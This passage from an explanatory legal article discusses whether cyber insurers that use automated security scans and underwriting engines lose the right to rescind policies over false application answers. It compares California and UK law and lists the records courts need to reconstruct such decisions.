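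A cyber insurer could try the same argument against a firm that knew all its backups had failed but was never asked about backups. The firm could reply that the insurer gave up its right to that information by choosing a two-question form and making its other security questions optional. The embezzlement was also an extreme fact, since the policy covered seizure by the government. It would be much harder to argue that every applicant should volunteer ordinary security weaknesses.

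### When the insurer's own scan showed the truth

A 2024 application form from Coalition asks whether the firm enforces MFA for remote desktop connections, and the firm can answer that it allows no remote access. Suppose a firm gives that answer, Coalition's scan finds a remote desktop open to the internet on the firm's own server, and the engine issues the policy anyway. After a ransomware attack, the firm could argue that the insurer waived its right to rescind the policy by ignoring the scan result.

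California law supports this argument. An insurer can lose its right to information if it fails to ask about facts "distinctly implied" by what it already has, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code § 336*. The opinion in FindLaw's *Star Insurance Company v. Sunwest Metals, Inc* shows how the rule works. Star insured scrap dealers against fire only if paper and plastics brought in no more than 15% of their revenue. Sunwest's broker said that nearly all its revenue came from metal, but almost 66% came from paper. Sunwest's website advertised paper recycling, and three inspections found it. Star asked the broker about this several times but accepted answers that didn't address the evidence. After a fire in 2013, Star rescinded the policy. The Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment for Sunwest in 2017, finding that Star had to investigate the broker's answers as well as ask questions.

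Vague signs of a false answer aren't enough to hold the insurer responsible for missing it. In Bhakta, a woman said she had never had treatment or advice for heavy drinking, and died two months after applying for life insurance. Her husband argued that slightly abnormal blood tests and an episode of depression should have alerted the insurer. The court disagreed because these signs only vaguely suggested the truth. An older California Supreme Court decision is a closer parallel to a scan. The insurer's medical examiner might have seen an applicant's surgical scar, but this didn't excuse the applicant's false answers about her medical history, because the scar didn't reveal the reason for the operation.

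Applied to answers on Coalition's form, these cases suggest the following results in California.

| Answer | Scan result | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No remote access allowed | Open remote desktop on the firm's server | Strong argument for waiver |
| MFA enforced on the VPN | VPN login page | Insurer can probably rely on the answer |
| Weekly backups kept on a separate network | Nothing relevant | Insurer can rely on the answer |

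In the last two rows, the insurer's best reply is that an outside scan can't check internal controls. This would have worked well for Travelers, since a scan wouldn't normally show whether administrators needed MFA to log in to internal servers. In the first row, an insurer could also defend itself by showing that the scan is often wrong or that the server might have belonged to someone else. But an insurer that declines other applicants over the same kind of finding would struggle to argue that the finding was too unreliable to investigate.

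### When a scan could have shown the truth

If the insurer never ran a scan, the policyholder's argument is weaker. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Avoiding Arguments Regarding Waiver of the Right to Rescind* reports that California courts let insurers rely on answers without verifying them, and that one court found no waiver when an insurer broke its own investigation guidelines. In 2007, a federal appeals court stated a broader test, under which an insurer can't rescind if it had enough information to make a reasonably prudent person inquire further, according to Ervin Cohen & Jessup's *Exceptions to Insurers' Right to Rescind for Inaccurate Information*. Even this test depends on what the insurer already had. HeplerBroom's *Insurer Seeks Rescission Due to Misrepresentation in an Application for Insurance* notes that some states don't require insurers to verify answers independently.

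These rules could discourage insurers from scanning, because an insurer that scans and ignores the result may lose the right to rescind the policy, while one that doesn't scan keeps that right. But scans prevent enough losses that few cyber insurers would give them up for this reason.

Evidence held by another company is also less useful to the policyholder. In a 2025 California case described in Mondaq's *No Second Bite at the Apple*, an insurer could rescind even though its parent company had received the missing facts three years earlier. Carlton Fields' *Eighth Circuit Rules That Concealment or Fraud Provision Can Bar Coverage* describes another case, in which a local agent had learned of a foreclosure while working for other underwriters, and the court refused to treat the insurer as knowing about it. A carrier could make the same argument about a scan that its MGA ran last year for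 a different carrier. The argument would be harder to make if the MGA had used the scan to issue the carrier's own policy, because the MGA was then acting for the carrier.

### Evidence that arrives after the policy starts

Monthly scans can reveal a false answer on an application long before a claim. An insurer may lose its right to rescind a policy if it doesn't act promptly after learning the truth, or if it renews the policy while investigating, according to Miller Nash's *When the Application Is the Risk of Rescission*. *Insurer Waited Too Long To Void Policies Over Alleged Fraud* (Patti, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court applying New York law ruled that an insurer had sued too late because it had discovered the alleged fraud more than two years earlier. A scan's recorded date could establish when the insurer learned the truth.

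Estoppel, a related defence, stops an insurer from going back on its words or conduct if a policyholder reasonably relied on them and would be harmed by the reversal. A firm that delayed a repair because of Coalition's assurance about findings made after binding would have a good argument for estoppel if Coalition later refused a claim over the same finding.

### How UK law differs

In the UK, the *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If the insurer doesn't ask, the business needn't disclose what the insurer already knows or ought to know, but this doesn't excuse a false answer to a direct question. To get a remedy, the insurer must also show that a fair presentation would have led it to refuse the policy or offer different terms, which is hard if its scan had already revealed the truth.

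The *Insurance Act 2015* defines an insurer's knowledge by what is known or readily available to the individuals who take part in the decision. According to the official notes to the Act, an underwriter should make a reasonable effort to search the insurer's electronic records, which should include a stored scan. This definition is hard to apply when an engine accepts the application and no individual takes part. A court might consider what the staff who wrote the engine's rules knew, or treat the scan as available to whoever supervises the engine.

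Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* (July 2026) argues that once AI tools are standard in the market, courts could treat an insurer as knowing whatever such a tool would have found, even if the insurer didn't use one. No court has yet decided this point.

UK law also allows a less drastic remedy than rescission. If the misstatement was neither deliberate nor reckless and the insurer would have issued the policy at a higher premium, the *Insurance Act 2015* allows it to reduce the claim proportionately. A firm that paid £1,500 for a policy that should have cost £2,000 would receive 75% of its claim, or £75,000 of a £100,000 loss. The insurer can still avoid the whole policy if the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, or if it wouldn't otherwise have issued the policy.

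### Who vouches for the answers?

Digital attestation puts most of the responsibility for accuracy on the applicant. Cowbell has offered partners an optional step in which the client activates cover by confirming that the underwriting information is accurate and accepting the terms. When a platform such as Sayata has prefilled the security answers, the client adopts the platform's guesses as its own statements with one click. An owner who confirms that the firm keeps offline backups, without asking whoever runs its computers, may learn only after an attack that it has none.

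The exact words of the declaration matter. The person who signs Coalition's 2024 form declares, after "reasonable inquiry", that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge. That could protect an owner who asked the IT provider and received a wrong answer, but it is less helpful to one who asked nobody. Hunton's *Policy Misrepresentations Carry Insurance Rescission Risks* explains that without such a qualification, an insurer may not need to prove that the applicant knew the answer was false. Applicants must also tell Coalition about changes between the application and the start of cover, so a firm that switches off MFA in between can't rely on its answer having been true when it signed.

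If an answer is materially wrong, Coalition reserves the right to refuse a claim related to the misstatement or, where the law allows, to rescind the policy. If a firm wrongly said that it confirmed payment requests by phone, Coalition could refuse a claim for payment fraud but probably not one for ransomware. Rescission would remove cover for both. An insurer can also write the subject of an answer into an exclusion. A New York federal court enforced one such exclusion without considering whether the false answer was material, according to Carlton Fields' *New York Federal Court Enforces Exclusion Barring Coverage for Claims*.

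If the broker supplied the false answer, the policyholder may be able to recover from the broker. Sunwest didn't know what its broker had told its insurer, Star, and the broker settled with Sunwest for $535,000. The court deducted the part of the settlement that covered the fire loss, about $232,000, from the $978,000 that Star owed. An agent who knew the truth may instead have to repay the insurer, according to IRMI's *When Agents or Applicants Lie to Insurers*. Cozen O'Connor's *State by State Rescission Standards* says that in Alabama, an insurer can't use a misrepresentation as a defence if its own agent was at fault and the policyholder took no part. A firm could try to argue that the same principle applies when the insurer's own software filled in the wrong answer, although having clicked to confirm that answer would weaken the firm's argument.

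### A loss before a contingency is met

If a firm hasn't met a pre-bind condition, it has no cover and bears any loss itself. It might recover from its broker if the broker had the required document but didn't upload it, or told the firm that cover had started.

A post-bind condition works differently because the policy is already active. At-Bay, for example, allows 30 days for a signed application before it cancels. If an attack happens on day 10, before At-Bay receives the application, the carrier should pay unless the binder provides otherwise, because cancellation normally ends cover only from the date it takes effect. If the signed application then shows that an earlier answer was false, the carrier may still try to rescind the policy.

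The insurer can also miss its own deadline. If nobody cancels the policy on day 30 and the attack happens on day 45, the policy is probably still in force. State law usually requires notice before a cancellation, and an insurer can't easily give that notice after the loss. The carrier would pay first and might then claim against the MGA for failing to follow up. The same would apply if an MGA's employee or software marked a condition as met by mistake. But if the client uploaded a false statement to meet the condition, the dispute would be about misrepresentation.

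### Records that would let a court reconstruct the decision

Courts deciding these disputes need to establish what information the engine had and how it used it.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Scan evidence, with its date and the link between the system and the firm | Whether the finding was true and contradicted an answer |
| Answers and attestation, including who entered or prefilled each answer | Who made a false statement |
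| Version of the rules and pricing model | Whether a true answer would have changed the decision |
| Reason for any referral | Whether the insurer had noticed the problem |
| Reviewer's note | What the reviewer asked, and why the reply was good enough |

Keeping the version of the rules that was used could make rescission disputes much easier to decide. When an underwriter made the decision, the insurer usually has to rely on that person's testimony, after an expensive claim, about what they would have done. An insurer that has kept the old version of its engine can rerun the application with the true answer. Under Cowbell's 2024 rules for Prime 100, for example, an applicant that didn't verify suppliers' bank accounts lost its cover for social engineering. If that were the only effect, a false answer about bank accounts would have made no difference to the firm's ransomware cover.

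If rerunning the application with the true answer produces the same policy, that result would damage the insurer's case for rescission. In July 2025, a Texas federal judge dismissed an insurer's suit to rescind a liability policy, partly because the insurer hadn't shown that it relied on the alleged misstatements, according to Mealey's *Judge Tosses Suit Seeking Policy Rescission Regarding Coverage For Underlying Case* (2025). A cyber insurer would face the same problem if its underwriting engine ignored the applicant's answer about multifactor authentication (MFA). If the true answer would have sent the application to an underwriter, a rerun can't show what the underwriter would have decided, and notes from similar referrals become the best evidence.

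The other records can also help either side. If a reviewer asked about the open remote desktop and received false proof that the firm had closed it, a note of that exchange would help the insurer. A note that the reviewer saw the finding and approved the policy without asking about it would help the policyholder.

Policyholders need to get these records early. In the 2025 California case about the parent company, the policyholder obtained the helpful emails only through a separate suit against its brokers, and it still lost its coverage. National Law Review advises firms to keep their own dated configuration reports, logs and test results. A firm that saves proof of its MFA settings on the day it signs the application can show that its answer was true without relying on the insurer's records.
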